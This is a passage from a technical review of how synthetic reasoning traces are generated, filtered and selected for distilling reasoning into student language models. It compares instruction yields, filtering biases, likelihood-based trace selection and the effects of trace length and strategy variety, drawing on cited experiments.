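| Instruction | A's success rate | Share of A's data | B's success rate | Share of B's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | 60% | 60% | 20% | 18% |
| "Solve it, then check the result" | 30% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| "List what is known, then solve it" | 10% | 10% | 40% | 36% |

Both datasets use the same questions, instructions and number of attempts, but step-by-step traces make up 60% of A's data and 18% of B's. If a student trained on A's data did better than one trained on B's, the reason could be the mix of traces rather than the quality of A's reasoning.

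A team can balance the mixture by generating until it has the same number of traces for each instruction. Keeping K traces takes about K / s(m,i) attempts. For 500 traces per instruction, A needs 833 + 1,667 + 5,000 = 7,500 attempts and B needs 2,500 + 1,000 + 1,250 = 4,750. Two thirds of A's attempts go to the instruction with its lowest success rate. These estimates are uncertain. If a pilot run of 200 attempts gives a success rate of 10%, the 95% interval is about 6% to 14%, so 500 traces might take anywhere from 3,500 to 8,500 attempts.

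Many pipelines also filter on length or format. If q(m,i) is the share of correct traces that pass these filters, the yield is s(m,i) · q(m,i), which replaces s(m,i) in both formulas. An instruction can have a low yield because its traces are too short, even if nearly all are correct.

### Which questions survive the filter

For the same reason, easy questions are overrepresented among the kept traces. Suppose a generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its success rate is 50%, but 90% of the kept traces come from the easy half. Keeping at most one trace per question reduces the imbalance. With eight attempts at each question, the generator would solve nearly all of the easy ones and 57% of the hard ones, so 64% of the kept traces would come from the easy half.

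Some filters remove the easiest questions. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, had a generator solve each problem four times, then dropped the problems it always solved and those it never solved. This cut their data from 84,641 samples to 19,543. In the example above, the rule would drop 66% of the questions in each half. But other filters add to the imbalance. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, reject a synthetic question if the most common of several answers differs from the answer written with the question, assuming the question is mislabelled or too hard.

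The bias towards easy questions may do less harm than it seems. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Qwen scored 21.2% on 256 competition problems after training on traces from problems that QwQ usually solved, and 19.4% after training on traces from problems that QwQ rarely solved. Training on the harder problems gave a better result when only the most common of 64 answers was marked (35.9% against 31.6%). Both differences are small for a test of this size. Fifty traces can teach a habit of reasoning but few new methods, so a large dataset might suffer more from a lack of hard problems.

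An instruction with a low success rate can still be valuable if it helps the generator solve questions it otherwise misses. Suppose generator A always solves the same 600 of 1,000 questions with "think step by step", so repeating that instruction only produces more solutions to those 600. If A solves only 100 questions with the listing instruction, but 80 of them are among the 400 it missed, then trying that instruction once on each of the 400 adds solutions to 80 new questions.

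*Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a question that GPT-4 answered correctly under only one of four instructions. The question asked it to put five sentences of a story in order. GPT-4 failed with its default instruction, with a request for a chain of thought and with a request to explain its answer. It succeeded with a five-step procedure written for that type of task. This single example was chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how common such questions are. The IFEval prompts that models passed only with thinking on, or only with it off, are better evidence that different ways of working succeed on different questions.

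The story question also shows a weakness of filtering by final answer. When asked to explain its answer, GPT-4 gave the wrong order and then an explanation with the right one, so a program that checks only the answer would discard a good explanation. The opposite error, keeping bad reasoning because the answer is correct, may be more common. When Cao and colleagues translated reasoning steps into formal logic, a solver disproved 39.3% of the steps in traces with correct answers and 52.4% in traces with wrong ones. Some of the disproved steps may be mistranslations, but the two figures are surprisingly close. Du and colleagues trained a student on 50 QwQ traces with wrong final answers, and it scored 21.2%, against 19.3% when trained on 50 traces with correct answers. A correct answer is therefore a rough guide to a trace's value for training.

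### Four ways to assign instructions

A team with several generators can give them all the same instruction, find the best instruction for each generator, keep an equal number of traces from each instruction in a pool, or choose an instruction for each question. The table shows how many attempts generators A and B would each need to produce 1,500 kept traces.

| Design | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Total |
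|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction for both ("Solve it, then check the result") | 5,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| The best instruction for each generator | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| A balanced pool | 7,500 | 4,750 | 12,250 |
| A choice for each question | Depends on overlap | Depends on overlap | – |

If the team uses one instruction for every question, the checking instruction needs the fewest attempts, although "think step by step" has the highest single success rate in the example. Choosing an instruction for each question could need even fewer. If the team already knew which instruction worked best on each question, the average success rate would be at least as high as that of any single instruction, but finding that out also takes attempts.

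Yu and colleagues found some evidence that instructions can keep the same ranking when the generator changes. The generator follows an instruction to write new questions with target answers. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, then writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. They compared three ways of writing 5,000 questions with the post-trained Qwen3-4B. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond.

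| How the generator wrote the data | Student's score | Questions kept by a majority-vote filter | Student's score after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer written directly | 42.7% | – | – |
| Question written directly, answer reasoned out | 49.5% | 69% | 53.6% |
| Reasoning before the question and the answer | 53.0% | 81% | 55.1% |

Yu and colleagues report similar trends when the base version of Qwen3-4B generated the data, so the ranking seems to hold despite a change in post-training. But both generators belong to one lineage. Filtering reduced the best method's lead over the next best from 3.5 points to 1.5, probably because much of that lead came from producing fewer bad questions. A team with a strong filter may therefore lose little by using a second-best instruction, apart from needing more attempts.

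The same instruction can still give very different yields with models from different developers. Cao and colleagues had three models rewrite reasoning traces to include short programs and the output each program should produce, then ran the programs to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted every output correctly in 71 of 103 traces (68.9%), Qwen3-235B in 65 (63.1%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 50 (48.5%). The gap between Claude and Qwen3 could easily be chance, but the one between Claude and DeepSeek is about three standard errors.

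Cao and colleagues argue that the two open models could produce equivalent data from a larger pool of traces. A larger pool could match the quantity, since DeepSeek would need about 2.1 traces for each success and Claude about 1.5. But if DeepSeek fails mainly on the longer traces, its data will still contain a different mixture. A conversion prompt tuned on DeepSeek might also narrow the gap.

*AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes instructions to one generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview. An agent running GPT-6 Astra reads the generator's attempts at terminal, web-search or programming tasks and writes instructions called "skills", such as checking a claim against independent evidence. The agent tests the skills on the generator, selects 512 traces, and trains a student model with 4 or 9 billion parameters. It then revises the skills based on the student's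 results.

In six settings, students trained this way scored 1.4 to 9.0 points higher than students trained on 512 random successful traces written without skills. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the 9-billion-parameter student scored 25.5% before training, 26.6% after training on unguided traces and 35.6% after training on the agent's selection. The same generator wrote both sets of traces, so the student could learn much more from it than the unguided traces had taught.

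These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the reported scores come from the best of up to five rounds, chosen by results on the test tasks. The best round beat the first by at least 2.2 points in every setting, so in the setting with the 1.4-point gain, the first round must have done worse than unguided traces. Chen and colleagues used only one generator, so the experiment can't show that another generator would need different skills. It is stronger evidence for tuning instructions than for tuning them separately for each generator.

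*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), which describes an open 70-billion-parameter model, has the largest pool of instructions in these studies. To generate mid-training data, the team wrote templates for over 100 reasoning behaviours and combined them with questions from real users. One template asks for an intuitive assessment, then a deliberate analysis, then a reconciliation of the two, and the team's example applies it to a question about how to have an epic water fight. Two post-trained Qwen models wrote the reasoning traces.

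Questions like that have no correct answer to check. If no filter removes traces, n(i) alone sets the mixture, and balancing it requires nothing extra. But poor traces stay in the data, and a template that suits the generator badly contributes as many traces as one that suits it well. The K2 Team wanted variety, including in subjects where answers are hard to verify. Its model's AIME 2025 score rose from 0% to 53.2% during mid-training, but that is weak evidence about the templates' effect, because the same data included solutions to a collection of over 250 million mathematics problems.

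A varied pool of instructions doesn't guarantee varied reasoning. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write school mathematics problems in the role of different people. The problems were as varied as a base model's by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but the researchers attribute most of the variety to incidental details from the roles. The same could happen with reasoning templates, so a team should check whether its traces use different methods or only different wording.

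Mitra and colleagues chose instructions by type of task, which comes close to choosing one for each question. They sorted 1,448 tasks into 126 sub-categories, gave the generator a separate instruction for each sub-category, and considered the student's performance when deciding which strategy to teach. Some instructions asked for a direct answer. Choosing by type takes much less computation than searching for an instruction for each question, and it works to the extent that questions of the same type need the same approach.

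Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, gave the generator hints for each question. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved a problem, reviewed its solution and wrote short reusable hints, such as a reminder to count cases without overlap. It then solved the problem again using those hints. Student models trained on the hinted solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 than those trained on ordinary solutions, at nearly every output limit. The four students came from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, so the benefit wasn't limited to one model family.

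The hints barely changed the generator's success rate, from 42.7% without them to 44.4% with them. A team that chose instructions by success rate would have had little reason to use them. The experiment doesn't show whether choosing hints for each question improved the solutions more than a fixed set of general hints would have. Chen and colleagues mention a more direct example of the design, PROOF-Gen, which optimises a prompt separately for each task to recover correct traces where the generator had failed.

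### Twice the yield and no better student

Du and colleagues tested how far prompting alone could make an ordinary post-trained model write like a reasoning model. They prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, express doubt, try several approaches and check its answer, and suggested phrases such as "Hmm, let me see...". A second prompt added 20 traces from QwQ as examples. The model answered 50 problems 1,024 times each, and the researchers kept correct solutions of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

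| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Traces | Average length | Student's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 2,499 | 1,162 tokens | 12.3% |
| Instructions and 20 examples | 4,953 | 1,214 tokens | 11.5% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 tokens | 19.3% |

If the 1,024 attempts per problem apply to each prompt, the yields were 4.9% and 9.7%. Adding examples roughly doubled the yield but did not improve the student model. The average lengths are barely above the 1,000-token minimum, so the length filter probably removed many correct solutions. Some of the increase in yield may have come from the examples making solutions slightly longer, rather than making the model right more often.

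Length doesn't explain why 50 QwQ traces worked so much better. QwQ traces averaging about 2,400 tokens still gave 19.7%, while handwritten solutions from experienced competitors, averaging around 3,000 tokens, gave only 4 to 6%. The phrasing doesn't seem to be the reason either. Du and colleagues deleted the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces, and the student still scored 18.7%. When they instructed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to insert self-checks into its own solutions, the scores stayed between 11.1% and 12.4%. The instruction apparently led the model to copy the wording of careful reasoning without the exploration behind it.

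The result may be specific to this generator and student. Smaller Qwen2.5 models did not benefit from the QwQ traces either, which suggests that the traces' fit with the student matters as well as their quality. Still, the experiment gives a strong reason not to treat yield as a measure of quality. Yield determines a dataset's cost and mixture, but measuring what the student learns from the data requires a trial on that student.

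### Drafting with one model and refining with another

Some pipelines divide the work between two models, so neither has to be good at every step. Cao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write the reasoning, because it could produce long exploratory traces cheaply, and Claude to convert the traces, because it followed the strict format more reliably. In BARE, a method from Zhu and colleagues, a base model writes varied drafts from three examples, and a post-trained model then improves each draft while keeping its idea.

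Post-training seems to narrow what a model writes. When Zhu and colleagues let two versions of Llama-3.1-70B choose topics for forum messages, the base model covered 19 of 20 topics and the post-trained model covered about two thirds. The base model's output also varied more on emails and school mathematics, but not on a programming task, where it copied phrases from the examples. Its drafts were usually less realistic than the post-trained model's.

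To measure the effect on a student model, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 synthetic mathematics problems with solutions and tested it on 500 GSM8K questions. It scored 17.8% with data from the post-trained model, about 22% with data from the base model, and 29.8% with base-model drafts refined by the post-trained model. The first two scores differ by less than two standard errors, while the first and third differ by more than four. The "101% improvement" in the paper's summary compares the post-trained Llama's data with drafts refined by GPT-4o, which gave 35.8%. When the same post-trained model writes the comparison data and refines the drafts, the relative gain is 60 to 67%.

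BARE generates new questions as well as solutions, so varied questions may account for much of its benefit. A pipeline that starts from a fixed set of questions would benefit less from a base model's variety. It also needs the base model to produce complete solutions, and whether the model does so depends heavily on the template and the opening of the reply.

### Keeping, varying or deleting the instruction

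Once the traces exist, developers must decide whether the student should see the instruction that produced them. If they delete it, the student learns a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ share(i | x) · p(y | x, i)

where share(i | x) is the share of traces for question x that came from instruction i. A student trained on A's data without the instructions would tend to reason step by step about 60% of the time, because A was good at it. If the developers keep the instructions, the student can learn to associate each style with the words that request it.

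Mitra and colleagues deliberately replaced every strategy instruction with the same general text, which told the model to be a cautious and helpful assistant. They call this prompt erasing. The student then had to infer from the question which strategy to use. This makes most sense when the instruction depends on the type of question, as it did in Orca 2, because the student can then predict the strategy from the question. If a pool of instructions is spread at random over the same questions, the student can't infer the strategy and can only learn the average mixture of strategies.

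Orca 2, which was trained with the instructions deleted, matched or beat models five to ten times its size on a range of tests. Didolkar and colleagues also left their hints out of the training text, and their student models improved. Both results show that deletion can work, but neither comparison measures what the students would have learned with the instructions left in.

Chen and colleagues made that comparison, and their results were the opposite of what prompt erasing would suggest. They trained students on identical traces, with or without the skills that had guided the generator, then tested all of them without skills. Keeping the skills in the training text raised scores in all six settings, by 2.2 to 4.0 points. They suggest that a visible rule helps the student learn when an action applies. For example, one skill explains when a script needs permission to run, and the generator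 used it to decide that a permission change was unnecessary. Without the skill, the student sees the decision but not the full rule. Deleting the instructions can also leave a trace that refers to text the student can't see. Some of Didolkar and colleagues' solutions, for instance, name the hint they use.

Six gains out of six are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison may favour keeping the skills. The agent had chosen its traces over several rounds in which every student trained with the skills visible, so the final selection may suit that condition. The best of those rounds was also partly lucky, and the students trained without skills did not benefit from such a selection. The 2-to-4-point benefit from keeping instructions is therefore less certain than the conclusion that deleting them isn't always preferable. The skills also contained rules and knowledge, which a phrase like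 "think step by step" does not, so deleting a short reasoning instruction may lose less.

The main risk of keeping a short phrase is that it becomes a trigger, as the experiments with "okay" and "duck duck goose" suggest. If every reasoning trace follows the same sentence, the student may reason less reliably without it, much as Olmo 3 32B did without the prompt from its reward training. Deleting the instruction doesn't remove this risk, because if the generator opens nearly every trace with the same word, that word can become the trigger instead.

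Varying the wording is a reasonable compromise for short instructions. Close synonyms seem to have nearly the same effect on a generator, so a team can rotate through paraphrases with little change in yield, and the student is less likely to depend on any one of them. The team could also delete the instruction from half of the traces, then test the student with and without it. There is a stronger reason to keep skills in the text when they state a rule or a fact, particularly if the trace refers to them.

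## Whether reasoning written by one model helps another

A high yield shows that an instruction suits the generator, but the student may still learn little from the traces. Researchers can test this by placing a trace in the student's prompt and checking whether it answers the question better, or by training the student on many traces and testing it on new questions.

The two tests can give different results. If a trace on the baker question ends with "so the answer is 28", any model that can copy a number will get that question right, but copying won't help it answer the next question.

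### A trace in another model's prompt

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three reasoning models (the generators) to four weaker ones (the receivers). The generators were two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The receivers were two smaller Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own traces. The questions came from recent AIME math competitions, MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on knowledge) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose answer is a completed grid).

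With the whole trace in the prompt, the receivers nearly matched the generators' accuracy. The average gap across the 12 pairs was 0.2 points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. Without a trace, the receivers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems, while the generators solved 70% to 84%.

To find out how much of this was copying, Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition, the receiver had to answer immediately. On AIME, only 5.5% of the receivers' first correct answers in this condition came before the trace stated the answer, so most of the success was copying. On ZebraLogic, 40% came before the trace gave the complete grid, but by the time a receiver first succeeded, the trace had given an average of 83% of the entries. On MMLU-Pro, 64% came before the trace stated the answer, probably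 because the receivers often knew it or could guess.

In the other condition, the receiver could continue the reasoning itself, and 88% of first correct answers on AIME came before the trace stated the answer. This figure overstates the help, since it includes problems that the receivers could solve alone. Better evidence comes from 494 cases in which a receiver failed without a trace but succeeded when given part of one that did not contain the answer. A language model classified 235 of these parts as offering a useful approach, such as an equation or a division into cases, 234 as offering intermediate results, and the rest as unclear. Some of the successes may be luck, because each receiver had up to ten chances. Still, unfinished reasoning from one model seems to help another continue, at least when the first model is stronger.

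*CoT-X* (2025) tested whether one model's reasoning traces help another answer 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing examinations. Four DeepSeek-R1 and four Qwen3 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote traces, which Qwen3-32B shortened to between 64 and 1,024 tokens. Each model then answered the questions using every model's traces, making 64 pairs of writer and answerer. Transfer was strongest between models of the same family, and DeepSeek-R1 traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek-R1 models.

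The second finding may only mean that the Qwen3 models are better at these questions. When each model used its own traces, Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which scored 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A Qwen3 model given a poor trace can still use its own knowledge to answer.

The family effect is harder to dismiss, because accuracy can't explain why R1 models would do better with R1 traces than with traces from the more accurate Qwen3 models. But the two families were not fully separate, because Qwen3-32B had rewritten every trace, and the R1 models that DeepSeek released in these sizes are Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's output.

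### Choosing the likeliest trace for each student

A model with a trace in its prompt only has to follow it, while a student has to learn to write such traces itself. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, suggest that this works best when the traces resemble what the student would already write. They think that training on unlikely text can damage what the student learned in pretraining. Their method, GRAPE, has three steps:

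1. Collect several good responses to each question, from different models or from existing datasets. Where an answer can be checked, keep only correct responses.
2. Calculate how probable each response is under the untrained student.
3. Keep the most probable response to each question and train the student on it in the usual way.

The score in step 2 is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens:

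log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every additional token lowers this sum, so short responses tend to score higher unless the sum is divided by the number of tokens. Suppose that three correct solutions to the baker question average −0.4, −0.9 and −1.5 per token under the student. GRAPE would keep the first, though another student might rank them differently. Scoring takes little compute because the student doesn't have to write anything.

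In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 350,400 questions with at least two responses each from the training data of two open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They trained students on the likeliest response, a random one or the least likely one. These are averages of six scores covering chat, knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. (The paper's table labels the least likely responses "Highest", apparently by mistake.)

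| Student | Likeliest | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

The order is the same for all three students. The differences are larger in mathematics, where Llama scored 32.1%, 27.9% and 22.9% on MATH. On general knowledge, Llama's differences are very small. However, nobody had checked these responses for correctness, so the least likely ones may also have been wrong more often.

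A smaller experiment used only step-by-step solutions filtered by their answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% with GRAPE's selection and 38.8% with solutions from only the strongest generator, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 56.7% and 42.9%. This is better evidence that the strongest generator isn't always the best, although the selected solutions also came from a wider range of models.

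A student model's own output is the data it would find most likely, but training on it worked badly. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions from an already trained copy of itself, it averaged 29.4%, compared with 36.8% when trained on the original dataset. They attribute this to a loss of variety. A response can be so familiar that the student has little to learn from it.

Later methods use related measures. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) generates several correct traces and uses the student's probabilities to choose among them. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate generator rephrase a few questions and picks the generator whose wording is most predictable to the student, which avoids generating full traces before choosing.

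### Eleven generators and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested GRAPE's criterion on long traces. Eleven reasoning models solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained five student base models separately on each generator's traces. They repeated the whole process three times. The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests for six of the generators and three of the students.

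| Generator | Its own score | Qwen3-14B as student | Llama-3.1-8B as student | Qwen2.5-3B as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 71.8% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 69.5% | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 54.1% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

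A generator's size had almost no correlation with its students' scores, and its accuracy correlated with them only weakly (0.23 on average). Students of Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored higher than students of a model from the same family with almost 60 times as many parameters.

Yang and colleagues' scores suggest that the value of a trace depends much more on the generator than on the student, although they conclude that it depends heavily on the student. When the 11 generators are ranked by each student's scores, the rankings nearly agree, with a Kendall's W of about 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the ten prompts that Hebenstreit et al. tried on six models. Using Qwen3-4B-Thinking for all five students would lower scores by only 0.3 points on average compared with using each student's best generator, while using GPT-OSS-20B would lower them by about 10. Four of the five students are Qwen models,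 which may raise the agreement, but the ranking for Llama was almost the same as theirs.

This doesn't tell a team in advance which generator to use. Yang and colleagues propose a measure for that purpose, the rank-surprisal ratio. A token's surprisal is −log p, so it is high when the token is improbable. Its rank is 1 if the student considers it the most probable next token, 2 if it is second, and so on. For a whole trace,

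ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 90% and rank 1 would have a ratio of 1/0.105 ≈ 9.5, so text that the student could have written itself scores badly. A token with a probability of 0.1% and rank 50 scores 50/6.9 ≈ 7.2. A token with a probability of 10% and rank 2 scores 2/2.3 ≈ 0.9. The measure therefore favours steps that the student probably wouldn't take but that are among its leading alternatives.

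The ratio's correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone, which is essentially GRAPE's criterion. Yang and colleagues then used each measure to choose one of 33 traces for every problem.

| Student | Random trace | Likeliest trace | Lowest ratio | Best single generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
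| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

Choosing the likeliest trace helped much less here than in GRAPE's own experiments. A language model that judged the traces' quality without any information about the student chose at least as well as the likelihood criterion for all five students. The ratio did better than both, but it beat the best single generator by only about half a point on average. Its main benefit is that it lets researchers avoid poor generators without training 55 combinations of generator and student.

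### Wrong answers and human solutions

A trace can also help train a student even if its final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written solutions with two sets of traces generated by Gemma 2 27B, one with right final answers and one with wrong ones. The table shows the best accuracy each student reached during training.

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
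|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP (programming) | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP (programming) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |

On GSM8K, wrong synthetic traces outperformed correct human solutions by at least six standard errors. On MATH-500, they did so by two points, which could easily be chance. On Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by calculating with a few given ones, correct traces did far better than wrong ones.

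Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that synthetic traces are closer to what the student would write. To test this, they had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human MATH solutions without adding detail. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the smaller Gemma student and from 30% to 37% for the larger one. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the model (perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, fell from 4.00 to 3.87). That may be too small a change to explain a seven-point gain, and the paraphrases may have helped because they were clearer.

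The second explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer often contains good steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers, all from Gemma 2 27B. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers had fundamental flaws. In one of those four, the model tried to count the ways to choose four courses. It counted some twice and missed others, but still arrived at the correct total of nine.

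Another experiment shows the limits of both explanations. Chandra and colleagues replaced some of the correct traces with deliberate nonsense full of invented formulas. Student accuracy fell from 23% with no nonsense traces to 18% when a quarter were nonsense, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Familiar wording did not make up for the bad reasoning. The student's loss at the start of training, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mix, compared with 0.86 for the human solutions.

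Filtering traces by their final answers is therefore still useful when they all come from one generator, especially on tasks such as Countdown, where a single wrong step ruins the result. It is a poor way to choose between sources, because a source whose answers are all correct can produce weaker students than one with no correct answers. For questions the generator never solves, a trace with one late mistake may be better than no trace, if the earlier steps have been checked.

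### Long traces and small students

A trace's length might also make it unsuitable for a student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten post-trained models on solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long traces with frequent checks, and the other from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short ones. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

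| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The results near the crossover are uncertain. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference between short and long traces for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Training also mattered. Long traces were much less of a disadvantage for a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size, and small base models had more difficulty with them than small post-trained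 ones.

Li and colleagues also compared traces from large and small models, but the evidence here is weaker. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 3.5 points lower with traces from a 72-billion-parameter model than with traces from a 3-billion-parameter one, though the difference disappeared once the student model reached 3 billion parameters. They suggest mixing traces to address both problems. Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.9% with one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone.

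Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, replied that these experiments did not compare the trained students with the same students before training. They made that comparison using the same code and data, and found that training had lowered the score in most cases, whichever traces the student received. The original experiments therefore mostly show which traces lowered scores less. They also found that an earlier remedy for the problem had seemed to work mainly because it involved fewer updates to the student's parameters.

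They then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the generators far outperformed the students, so that the students had something to learn. They also used every correct trace from each generator, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both generators solved. The smallest students did worse with long traces than with short ones in only two of the ten tasks where training clearly helped. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, did better with long traces even under tight output limits. In the comparison of generator sizes, small students learned better from weaker generators in eight of 11 tasks, but the stronger generator was as good or better when it was much more accurate. Much of the stronger generator's advantage came from providing more correct traces to train on.

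Most of these results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the scores on individual tasks are unreliable. Even so, the reply is a good reason not to use short traces as a rule for small models. The rule is still common. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), for example, repeats it in a review of earlier work. It is safer to test the student before training, then try a small sample of each kind of trace.

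### Forward and backward reasoning

Developers can give a student several kinds of traces and let later training determine which it uses, rather than deciding in advance which suit it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve* with two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the student applies a series of operations to a starting number, such as "start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2". In an inversion problem, it works out the starting number from the operations and their result, such as "adding 3 and multiplying by 2 gives 16".

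Forward reasoning applies the operations in order. On an inversion problem, this produces an equation, 2(x + 3) = 16, that the model still has to solve. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from the end, so 16 becomes 8 and then 5. Either method can solve either type of problem, but forward reasoning is much easier on evaluation problems and backward reasoning is much easier on inversion problems. The real problems used remainders after division by 11, with symbols in place of the numbers, so that the student could not rely on familiar arithmetic.

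Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five steps. The solutions were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture of the two. The researchers then trained each copy with rewards for correct answers on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

| Solutions in the training data | Before rewards | After rewards | After rewards, evaluation | After rewards, inversion |
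|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Mixed | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Each student with one strategy mastered the type of problem that strategy suits and stayed near chance on the other. The mixed student learned within about 40 updates to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems. All three repetitions gave the same result. Training with rewards did not produce a strategy that was missing from the solutions.

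Before training with rewards, the mixed student chose a strategy at random and scored 10 points lower than the forward-only one. A team that planned to train only on traces would therefore have chosen the wrong dataset if it had relied on the scores from after the training with rewards.

The experiment also gave each problem type one clearly better strategy, which real questions seldom have. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training with rewards settled on a single output format, and sometimes a worse one. Having a variety of strategies gives later training something to select from, but doesn't guarantee that it will select a good one.

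### Fitting the data or varying it

The case for fitting traces to each student is weaker than GRAPE's first results suggested. In Yang and colleagues' study, the generators ranked similarly for most students, and choosing traces for each student gained about 0.9 points over using Qwen3-4B-Thinking for all. A team with several students would probably gain more from finding a good generator than from building a dataset for each student. Fitting makes more sense with only one student, or when the available traces vary greatly in quality and nobody knows which generator is good.

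The evidence for variety comes from a more artificial experiment, but the effect was much larger, 37 points over the better single strategy. The effect also depends on training with rewards afterwards.

The two approaches can conflict. If a student model already tends to reason forward, choosing the most likely trace for every question could remove most of the backward solutions, leaving later training little to select from. Applying the fitting measure within each strategy could avoid this by keeping the most suitable forward solution and the most suitable backward one, but none of these experiments tried it.

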